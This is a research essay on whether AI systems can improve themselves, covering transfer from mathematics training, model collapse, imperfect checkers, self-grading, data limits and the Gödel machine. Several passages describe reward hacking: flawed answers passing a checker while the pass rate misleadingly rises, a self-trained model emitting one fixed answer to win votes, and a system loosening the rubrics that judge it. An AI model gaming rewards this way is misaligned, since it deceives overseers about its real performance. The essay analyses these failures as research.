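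Coding improves more reliably than most other skills. Yin and colleagues trained their model on 5,000 contest problems, almost none of which involved programming, and its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that HumanEval scores held steady or rose slightly after mathematical training with several methods.

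*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that training on mathematics harms coding. After a 7-billion-weight model was trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, its average on two tests of writing short Python programs fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. A general loss of coding skill is unlikely to explain these opposite changes. The prompts may explain them, because the team gave the model worked examples for MBPP but none for HumanEval, and found elsewhere that mismatched prompt templates severely reduce scores. Training the same base model on a narrower task, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, lowered its HumanEval score to 23.8%.

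Subjects that depend on background knowledge gain much less. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics, coding, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. It improved at mathematics and coding but got worse at the knowledge-based subjects. Overall it gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else, and the gap widened as training continued. But a 3-billion-weight Llama model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics under the same training. Hu and colleagues reasonably suggest that subjects differ because mathematics and code both proceed by precise steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence.

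Training on mathematics improves conversation, though far less than training on conversation does. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests, Yin and colleagues found that mathematical training raised the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while training on conversation raised it to 61.2%.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, mathematical training did little to improve logical reasoning, even though logic might seem to be the skill closest to mathematics. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Mathematical training raised a model's score from 21.3% to 30.3%, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 97.7%.

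The tests most relevant to AI research have a model use tools over many steps, and the effects are small or contradictory. *ROSS* (2026) reports that a further round of training on mathematics raised a model's score for multi-step tool use from 44.1% to 45.6%. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a different tool-use score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% for Qwen and rose from 43.3% to 52.6% for Gemma.

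### Other subjects improve mathematics too

Comparing a model before and after training cannot show whether the mathematics mattered or whether any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. Yin and colleagues tested this by training the same model on 5,000 conversation prompts, with a second model scoring each reply for overall quality without seeing a correct answer. The conversation-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH-500 (79.2% against 79.8%) and HumanEval (82.3% against 82.9%). It was somewhat further behind on AIME problems (11.7% against 14.3%) and MBPP (56.4% against 61.1%).

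Yang and colleagues found much the same with science questions, logic problems and other puzzles. Training on any of them raised the MATH-500 score by 18 to 24 points, compared with 26 for training on mathematics. They suggest that the model's original training had already included a great deal of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement learning would help it use what it had learned. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this with experiments in six subjects. Performance in mathematics, coding and science, all common in the original training data, improved readily with training in other subjects.

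This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable. It also weakens the argument for self-improvement through mathematics. If mathematical training improves coding mainly by bringing out what the model already knows, the benefit should run out once the model uses that knowledge consistently, and proving harder theorems would not keep improving its code in this way. Yin and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on conversation prompts. Most of the improvement in mathematics and coding appeared with only 1,000 prompts, while conversation quality kept rising with more.

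Some evidence suggests a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues gave their models 1,024 attempts at each problem in BoxNet, a reasoning task outside mathematics that the base models rarely solved. Qwen solved 34% of the problems before mathematical training and 51% after, and Gemma went from 16% to 30%. If Yue and colleagues were right, that many attempts should have closed most of the gap between the base and trained models. The training may still have amplified strategies that the base models used too rarely to show up even in 1,024 attempts.

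Developers can avoid some of the damage by mixing mathematics with other training material. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell to 25.4%, compared with 38.3% after training on science alone. The opposite order gave 40.8%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, both higher than training on that subject alone, but the mathematics score was about two points lower. Yin and colleagues replaced half of their mathematics prompts with conversation, keeping the same reward model, and raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.3% to 54.0% with almost no loss on MATH-500.

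Training on a mixture of subjects does not preserve every skill, however. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics, Qwen improved further at both, but its scores for tool use and following instructions remained well below the base model's.

### Correlations between benchmark scores

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

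These correlations do not show that learning mathematics caused the other gains. Suppose a company doubles both its mathematics data and its coding data for each new model. Scores in both subjects will rise together even if training on one does nothing for the other. Larger models and better initial training also raise many scores at once. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks covering long periods inflate the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

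Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what benchmark scores have in common. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that account for the rest. The first sum, or component, gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and captured about half the variation, so it resembles a general ability.

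A weaker second component separated models good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models held the top five places on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The component was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on software agents.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength in agentic work did not bring equal strength in mathematics. By May 2026 the difference was shrinking.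 Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics ratings of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general ratings. That could reflect transfer or more practice at mathematics, and the ratings cannot distinguish between the two.

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", and it exists within mathematics too. Before AI systems began solving famous open problems, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were better than Litt at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry, even though they could recall much of its literature. Litt guessed that developers had more data on inequalities and could generate it more easily. Models may have since overcome this weakness, but at the time, being able to recall a field's results did not enable a model to prove new ones.

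### Shared habits or separate practice

Training on mathematics might improve other abilities by teaching general habits of work, such as planning, backtracking from dead ends and checking each step. If so, the model should improve on tasks it has never practised, and most clearly on tests of the habits themselves. Alternatively, each skill may need its own practice. In that case, gains should shrink as tasks become less like mathematics, and a little direct practice on a task should help more than a lot of mathematics.

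Two experiments come close to testing a single habit on its own. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), a small model learned to pick the correct solution from several candidates. Training on mathematical solutions also made it better at picking correct programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised mathematics problems while a teacher commented on its attempts. After this training, its first attempts at coding problems were no better, but it improved more over several rounds of feedback. The model had apparently learned to use criticism, which would be valuable in research.

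Other results suggest that abilities need separate practice. The knights-and-knaves scores are the clearest example. The widening gap that Hu and colleagues measured is also hard to explain by general habits, which should keep helping as they get stronger. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) found that written lessons from 64 mathematics problems gave a model little or no help with 250 others, whereas lessons from interactive environments helped with new cases. The paper's explanation is that a self-contained mathematics problem reveals little about the next one, while an environment's rules stay the same.

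Cheng and colleagues offer a theory that allows for both kinds of result. They treat an answer as two steps, choosing a strategy z and then carrying it out. Training on a mathematics problem x changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and the change spreads to a new problem x′ according to how similarly the model represents the two. With a single training problem, their result is

π_new(z | x′) ∝ π_old(z | x′) × [π_new(z | x) / π_old(z | x)]^c

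where c measures the overlap between the problems. If c is zero, nothing transfers. Suppose that mathematical training raises the use of careful calculation from 20% to 80% and lowers the use of quick recall from 80% to 20%. The ratios are 4 and 1/4. If c is 0.5, their square roots, 2 and 1/2, apply to the new problem. A model that had used each strategy half the time there will now calculate 80% of the time. If calculation is the right strategy, the training has helped. If the problem calls for recall, the same training has made the model worse at it.

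The theory greatly simplifies real models, but it explains why the same round of training can improve coding and harm the recognition of invented facts. Cheng and colleagues also found some direct support for it in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. After mathematical training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. According to the theory, mathematics teaches habits that help only when the new task calls for them.

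AI research calls for some of the same habits as mathematics, but it also involves running experiments for hours, working in large bodies of code and deciding what to try next. Direct practice seems to work well for at least part of this. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a single pass through 1,700 expert-built software tasks improved a model's scores on all six outside benchmarks tested, including one whose tasks last several hours, much longer than any training task. A company that wants a model to do AI research would therefore probably gain more from a few thousand well-made research tasks than from more theorems, as long as it had a reliable way to grade the results.

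## Training data where answers cannot be checked exactly

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean. A legal opinion, business plan or experimental proposal can be better or worse, but no program can mark it simply right or wrong. To use the mathematical training loop on such work, developers have to train models on unchecked output, or on output that passed a checker that sometimes makes mistakes.

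### Model collapse

Training on unchecked output leads to a predictable failure called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models in which each model learns from the previous one's output. Rare kinds of content disappear first, and later models produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

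The main cause is sampling error. Suppose one document in 500 mentions some unusual fact, and each model writes 500 documents to train the next. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (0.998)^500, about 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. A fact that survives one generation faces a similar risk in the next. The damage can be worse if the model is too simple to represent the data or the training procedure fails to find the best fit. But sampling error can cause the loss on its own. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last one, the curve's width eventually shrinks to zero.

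They also trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

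Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data whenever they train a new model. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. The models got worse when the stories produced by each generation of models replaced the previous ones, but not when the new stories were added to the old ones.

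A simple linear model shows why. Count the error from fitting the original data as one unit. After n rounds, the total error is

- n, if new data replaces old data
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if each dataset is larger than the last but entirely synthetic
- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if synthetic data is added to everything that came before

After ten rounds these come to 10, 2.9 and 1.55. The first two grow without limit, but the third never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

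The third total is still more than 1, so in this theory, adding unchecked output limits the damage but doesn't make the model better than the first one. Some of the language models improved slightly, although the later ones also trained for more steps. In a test with pictures of faces, quality still fell slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The disagreement is partly over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided it if its error stays bounded, while other researchers count any loss of quality as collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that a loop with no outside information degrades, but that no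 practical system has to run that way. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs to avoid degrading.

### What an imperfect checker lets through

A checker can improve a model as well as prevent damage, because each decision to accept or reject adds information the model did not have. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each round the generator drew new digits, a checker picked out the most realistic 10%, and the generator retrained on those. After 40 rounds it scored 21.17 for realism (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the checker, image quality deteriorated badly.

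However, the best checker had learned from all 60,000 real images, so the generator was learning indirectly from data that people had already collected. With checkers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

Yi and colleagues explain this with a proof for linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers θ. Let θ_k be the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c the values at the centre of what the checker accepts. Then

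E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.8, only about 1% of the original squared distance remains after ten rounds. The noise fades as the amount of accepted data grows. The model therefore ends up at θ_c, whether or not θ_c is the truth. If the checker is slightly wrong, the model can improve at first, because filtering removes random errors, and then stop improving or get worse as it takes on the checker's own error. A checker can also be too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that if a checker knows only a limited range of cases, the data it selects is limited too, and this can itself bring on collapse.

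How much bad data gets through depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the checker. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The share of accepted data that is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are right, out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 51% of the accepted data is right. If only 1% of attempts are right, it accepts about 10 right ones and 99 wrong ones, and the share falls to 9%. The table shows the results for this checker and for two others that accept fewer wrong attempts but the same 95% of right ones.

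| Share of attempts that are right | Accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

Hard problems therefore produce the worst data, even though a model has the most to learn from them. If the model's success rate falls to a tenth, the checker must wrongly accept only about a tenth as many answers to keep the data equally good.

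Bad data does not always stop the loop. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted attempts in the same proportions, its success rate on the hard problem rises from 1% to 9%. Three more rounds with the same checker raise it to 48%, 90% and 99%. The rate rises because right attempts are more likely to pass the checker than wrong ones.

But this calculation assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to pass, when some mistakes are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1% of attempts are right and another 1% contain a flaw that the checker always misses. The checker accepts about 9% of the other wrong attempts, so it still accepts 10% of wrong attempts overall. The model's success rate rises to about 45% in four rounds, then falls to 26% after 20 rounds and 7% after 50, because the checker accepts every attempt with the hidden flaw but only 95% of correct ones. The share of attempts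 that pass rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the model was steadily improving. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving the work.

Under favourable conditions, models can learn even when many of their answers are marked incorrectly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to some training problems with the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the answers made little difference. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama models did clearly worse once half were wrong.

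However, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, so the experiment left out the hardest ones, where false acceptances do the most harm. Qwen's tolerance also seems to come from what it had learned earlier. On puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in ordinary training data, Qwen tolerated wrong answers no better than Llama did. A Llama model could learn with 70% of the answers wrong only after the team had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers.

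### Models that mark their own work

The checker that needs the fewest extra resources is the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-weight model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched it. This can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 40% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer is the most common, and training makes the model give it more often.

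At first the method did about as well as training on the true answers. With each of the three training sets, it roughly doubled the model's average score on separate contest problems. But on the largest set, of about 17,000 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 attempts agreed.

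*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training a model on the majority vote among its own answers drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1. The reward does not discourage this when that answer is wrong, so the model gives the wrong answer more and more often. Voting therefore fails on the problems a model usually gets wrong, which are also the ones where an imperfect checker produces the worst data.

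Shafayat and colleagues could keep the gains by stopping training when accuracy began to fall, which they detected using a small set of problems with known answers. This requires far fewer human answers than ordinary training, but it does require some. It also ends the loop, which would have to continue for recursive self-improvement.

Other models benefited less. When Rahman and colleagues tried majority voting, only models with extra mathematical training improved for long. One general model got better at science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. A reward based on the model's confidence in its own answer led to collapse in every setting, likely because, as Chen and colleagues describe, such rewards are highest for the mistakes made with the most confidence.

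Small changes can make voting more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question as a second source of votes. These votes stayed accurate during training, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting dropped sharply. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to win the vote with a fixed answer or a reaction to particular wording, but it would not correct a misunderstanding that affects both versions. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when training without known answers works. Some reported gains may also come from test questions that were in the model's original training data.

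Asking a model to criticise its own work has similar limits. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies revised their answers ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, they made substantive changes again.

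Outside checks don't guarantee stable training either. The same survey describes a model trained on programming tasks with a true pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of limiting how far a model drifts did not prevent the collapse.

### Written criteria and model judges

For work with no right answer, developers increasingly write down what a good answer should contain and have a model mark each item. Such a list is called a rubric. If criterion i has weight w_i, and c_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, a simple reward is

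r = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

A rubric for a research summary might give three points for stating the main result correctly, two for reporting the sample size and one for naming a limitation. A summary that left out only the sample size would score 4/6, or 0.67. Checking each item is easier for the judge than giving an overall mark, and people can see where the summary lost points. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by models are catching up with those written by experts, and that some research agents now improve the rubrics used to judge their work instead of retraining the underlying model.

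Rubrics make judgement more orderly, but meeting a rubric does not prove that an answer is good. Someone has to choose the criteria, and an answer can meet all of them and still be poor. For example, a summary could state the correct result, sample size and a limitation, then draw an absurd conclusion that no criterion covers. Training would tend to produce answers that exploit such gaps, much as it produced the fixed answer under majority voting. If the system also writes its own criteria, it could make them easier to satisfy instead of improving its work.

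Model judges are reasonably accurate, but less so than a proof assistant. Chen and colleagues cite early research that found about 80% agreement between model judges and people. The judges were also biased towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. Suppose a judge accepted 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. On a task where the model succeeds 10% of the time, only 31% of the accepted answers would be good. At a 1% success rate, only 4% would be good.

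The survey also cites research by Gao and colleagues, which found that when a model is trained against a learned judge, the true quality of its output rises at first and then falls, while the judge's scores keep going up. In a test called SoundnessBench, twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and they were consistently more optimistic than the human reviewers. If a company trained a model to propose experiments and used such a judge for the reward, it would risk teaching the model to write proposals that merely sound good.

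Even so, judges and trained graders work well enough to be useful. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached olympiad level with a trained grader, although experts marked the grader's first examples and kept making spot checks. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on a second model's scores made a model much better at conversation. That gain may be inflated, because both the training reward and the test result came from a model and may share the same biases.

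So the recipe works outside mathematics, at least for a while. Reliable improvement over many rounds needs a checker that is hard to fool, or regular correction from people or the outside world. Chen and colleagues say some researchers hope to get such a checker by training it along with the model, but it is an open question whether this removes the circularity or only shifts it elsewhere.

### How much human data is left

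If synthetic data depends on human data, the supply of human data could limit the feedback loop. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) states that demand for training data already far exceeds the supply of good human writing. Companies can still get more out of each document. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data as a possible bottleneck but also cites an argument that most progress in algorithms has the same effect as more data. If so, better algorithms could make up for a fixed supply.

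In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much data has mattered for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using different combinations of design and dataset, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

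The improvements from data and design were mostly independent, since adding a separate contribution from each explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. However, their separate savings in computing power, 12.0 and 3.7 times, do not simply multiply to about 44. The newest data and design together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

Most of the improvement in data came from better selection. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, using a classifier trained to predict which pages would help a model most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called progress in algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, agrees about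 recent years but sees signs that new algorithms are beginning to contribute more. Data contributed there too, because reinforcement learning became practical once good training data had produced models that sometimes succeed without help.

The study by Patel and Han has limits that matter for self-improvement. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from careful data selection, but a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Counting efficiency gains also undervalues advances in model design, many of which made it possible to train large models at all. The datasets were mostly different selections from the same collection of web pages, which Patel and Han call a "finite stock" because choosing better pages can only help so much. They did not test whether synthetic data can extend it.

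Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and checkers more than it needs text. These can take a lot of work to make. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. At that rate, 1,000 environments would take one person about 20 years. The employee described by Toner and colleagues made about that many with AI tools, so the labour needed can fall sharply. However, the number of environments doesn't measure their quality, and a model can exploit a badly designed one.

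### Reed's argument that practice data does not exist

Tom Reed accepts that AI companies may soon automate their own research but argues, partly from the cost of training environments, that this would not quickly produce a system that is better than people at everything. Such a system would need practice at each kind of work, and Reed argues that most of the necessary data can't be found or made inside a data centre. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. By this reasoning, an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would keep raising its scores without becoming much more useful.

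The argument starts from the premise that skill needs practice. Reed's evidence is that models' abilities are uneven. They outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were far from able to practise law, and they lost at tic-tac-toe. If models had one general ability that improved everything, they should not have such gaps. The experiments on transfer support a weaker version of this premise. Training on mathematics improved some other skills, but direct practice usually improved them far more.

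Reed then argues that companies don't have the data for most kinds of practice. The internet contains plenty of writing about how to negotiate, run a company or win a board game, but few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed compares training on text for most other jobs to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A model can learn to give advice that sounds right without being able to follow it successfully.

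Reed expects better learning algorithms to help little here, because a method that learned ten times as much from each example would still learn nothing about a task it had no examples of. This argument is too strong if it means that a model must have examples of the exact job. A new employee has usually never seen the company's records, but still becomes useful within months by applying what they know and learning from mistakes. An AI that learned as efficiently would need some time in the job, but not a vast dataset.

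The last premise is that companies cannot simulate the missing data. Reed argues that an automated researcher cannot tell whether a simulated success would count as a real one if it does not understand the task. This happens even in programming. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Training data with that error rate would be about as bad as the 51% in the earlier calculation.

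Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want only by choosing between real products at real prices. No simulation can contain this information, because it doesn't exist until people act. This argument is convincing for a new restaurant or consumer product, but less so for engineering, where the laws of physics are known and simulations already replace many experiments. Reed doubts that an AI could design a better military drone without seeing prototypes crash, but a good simulator could still reduce the number of crashes needed.

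If the premises hold, AI companies can get most of the data only by deploying models throughout the economy and persuading customers to share the results, or by recreating parts of the economy themselves, for instance by building factories and having workers wear cameras. Either would take years and a lot of money. One reader replied that the obstacle is smaller than it looks, because companies will first deploy AI in industries where that is easy, such as online software, and the data from those industries could improve the models' general ability.

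### Patel's reply

In a closely related objection, Cindy Wu argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and that Dwarkesh Patel had avoided this problem by assuming that AI would do the data work. Patel's reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), argues that good measures exist, that learning algorithms are general and that improving data does not require knowledge of every profession.

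Patel's first example of a measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Computers can calculate this exactly, and it has guided pretraining for years. Other measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, test learning more directly. An AI that improved on these measures could become better at learning in general, even if none of them resembled a particular job.

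Patel's best answer to Reed is that learning algorithms developed for one kind of task can work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for writing and images. The methods that taught models to reason began with school mathematics and simple programming, and developers now use them much more widely. An automated researcher working on tasks with clear answers could therefore discover a better learning algorithm. A model trained with that algorithm would still lack experience of most jobs, but it might need far less experience to learn them.

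Reed considers this possibility and doubts that researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test the algorithms on. Video games provide variety, but they have fixed rules and a clear score. Researchers can use them to measure how fast a model learns when feedback is immediate and accurate. A manager, however, may wait a year to find out whether a decision was good, and even then may not know why. Reed and Patel disagree mainly about whether an algorithm that excels at games would also learn quickly from such delayed and unclear feedback, and nobody has tested this directly.

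Patel's argument about data work is weaker. Patel says that pretraining data improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, and that machine-learning researchers made these improvements without being experts in anything else. If AI can do a machine-learning researcher's job, it should be able to do this too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly said that an automated researcher could improve filtering by trying many versions of a dataset, training a small model on each and keeping whatever worked.

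Patel and Han measured the value of filtering but not of synthetic data, so their study gives good evidence for only half of the claim. Filtering also requires existing text, whereas Reed's objection concerns skills for which nobody has recorded the data. Some evidence suggests that models are still poor at writing down how to do a job. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which instructions written by people raised AI agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by models made no measurable difference. Several teams have since built systems to close that gap by testing and revising the instructions.

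The shortage of data matters least for AI research. The work is done in code, which Reed already treats as an exception, and an AI company's staff produce records of experiments, failures and corrections every day. Reed's argument is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that makes AI much better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this outcome by distinguishing narrow abilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. In that case, a company could make rapid progress on its own research while its models improved at medicine or management only as fast as doctors and managers used them.

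## What proofs and faster algorithms can do for an AI system

Mathematics could improve AI directly, even if learning to prove theorems made a model no better at anything else. A system might prove that a change to its own code is an improvement, or find a faster algorithm for something AI companies compute all the time.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most literal form of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems used formulas that refer to themselves.

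The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. A proof searcher runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is the quantity to maximise. Usually that is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

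u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. Computing time, including time spent looking for proofs, counts against the system.

The searcher generates candidate programs, each called a switchprog, that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code. It tries to prove a statement about each one, called the target theorem:

u(run the switchprog now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

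Once it has a proof, the machine runs the switchprog. The new code may contain a different problem solver or a different proof searcher. It may also have a different utility function, if the change scores higher under the old one.

The right-hand side of the target theorem includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose one rewrite yields 5 units of reward, and the searcher would find another that yields 20 after a delay that loses 1 unit. If the machine can make only one of the two, waiting yields 19, so it can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function, but this does not guarantee that it will ever make one.

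### Why it remains theoretical

Schmidhuber's original searcher tries every program that could write a proof and gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 16⁻²⁰ of the time, or about one part in 10²⁴. If that program needs a million steps to write the proof, the whole search takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need nearly 40,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but such results ignore constant factors, including the factor of 10²⁴ here.

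Modern models find proofs far faster than this blind search, so the main difficulty now is stating what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, but "this new training method will make the model more useful" does not. To make it exact, someone would have to write axioms describing what users will ask and which answers will help them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, the effect of giving a coding agent a seemingly useful tool for running tests depends on how the agent's model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

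Proof works better for narrower claims. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. If the new version gives the same results in half the time, the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating its total expected reward.

Gödel's theorem also limits the machine, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine will therefore have to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about those improvements either. This reply is weak, because engineers routinely adopt changes based on experiments, without proof.

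### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that relies on proof also has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in their 2013 work on self-modifying AI.

Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T and is considering a successor that also uses T. The successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe. The machine cannot examine every future action in advance, so to approve the successor it needs a general principle:

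if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P. The machine can therefore prove this principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If it could prove the principle for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

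The machine could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, so this approach is a poor basis for self-improvement.

Schmidhuber counts it as an advantage of the Gödel machine that a proof of the target theorem also covers the later rewrites the new code will make. Löb's theorem makes such a proof hard to obtain when the new code keeps the old proof rules, but it doesn't block every rewrite. For example, a faster subroutine can be an improvement whatever the machine later proves, because the machine would find the same proofs with either version. Researchers have also devised systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and can trust their own future judgements in a limited sense, but the known algorithms are far too slow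 to use.

AI companies avoid the obstacle because they don't ask for a proof. They release a new model when it does well enough on tests. Tests can give wrong results, but they don't require the old model to verify the new one's reasoning.

### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can rewrite this program but not the model's weights. Chen and colleagues use the term "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent. Changing the harness is far cheaper than training a model.

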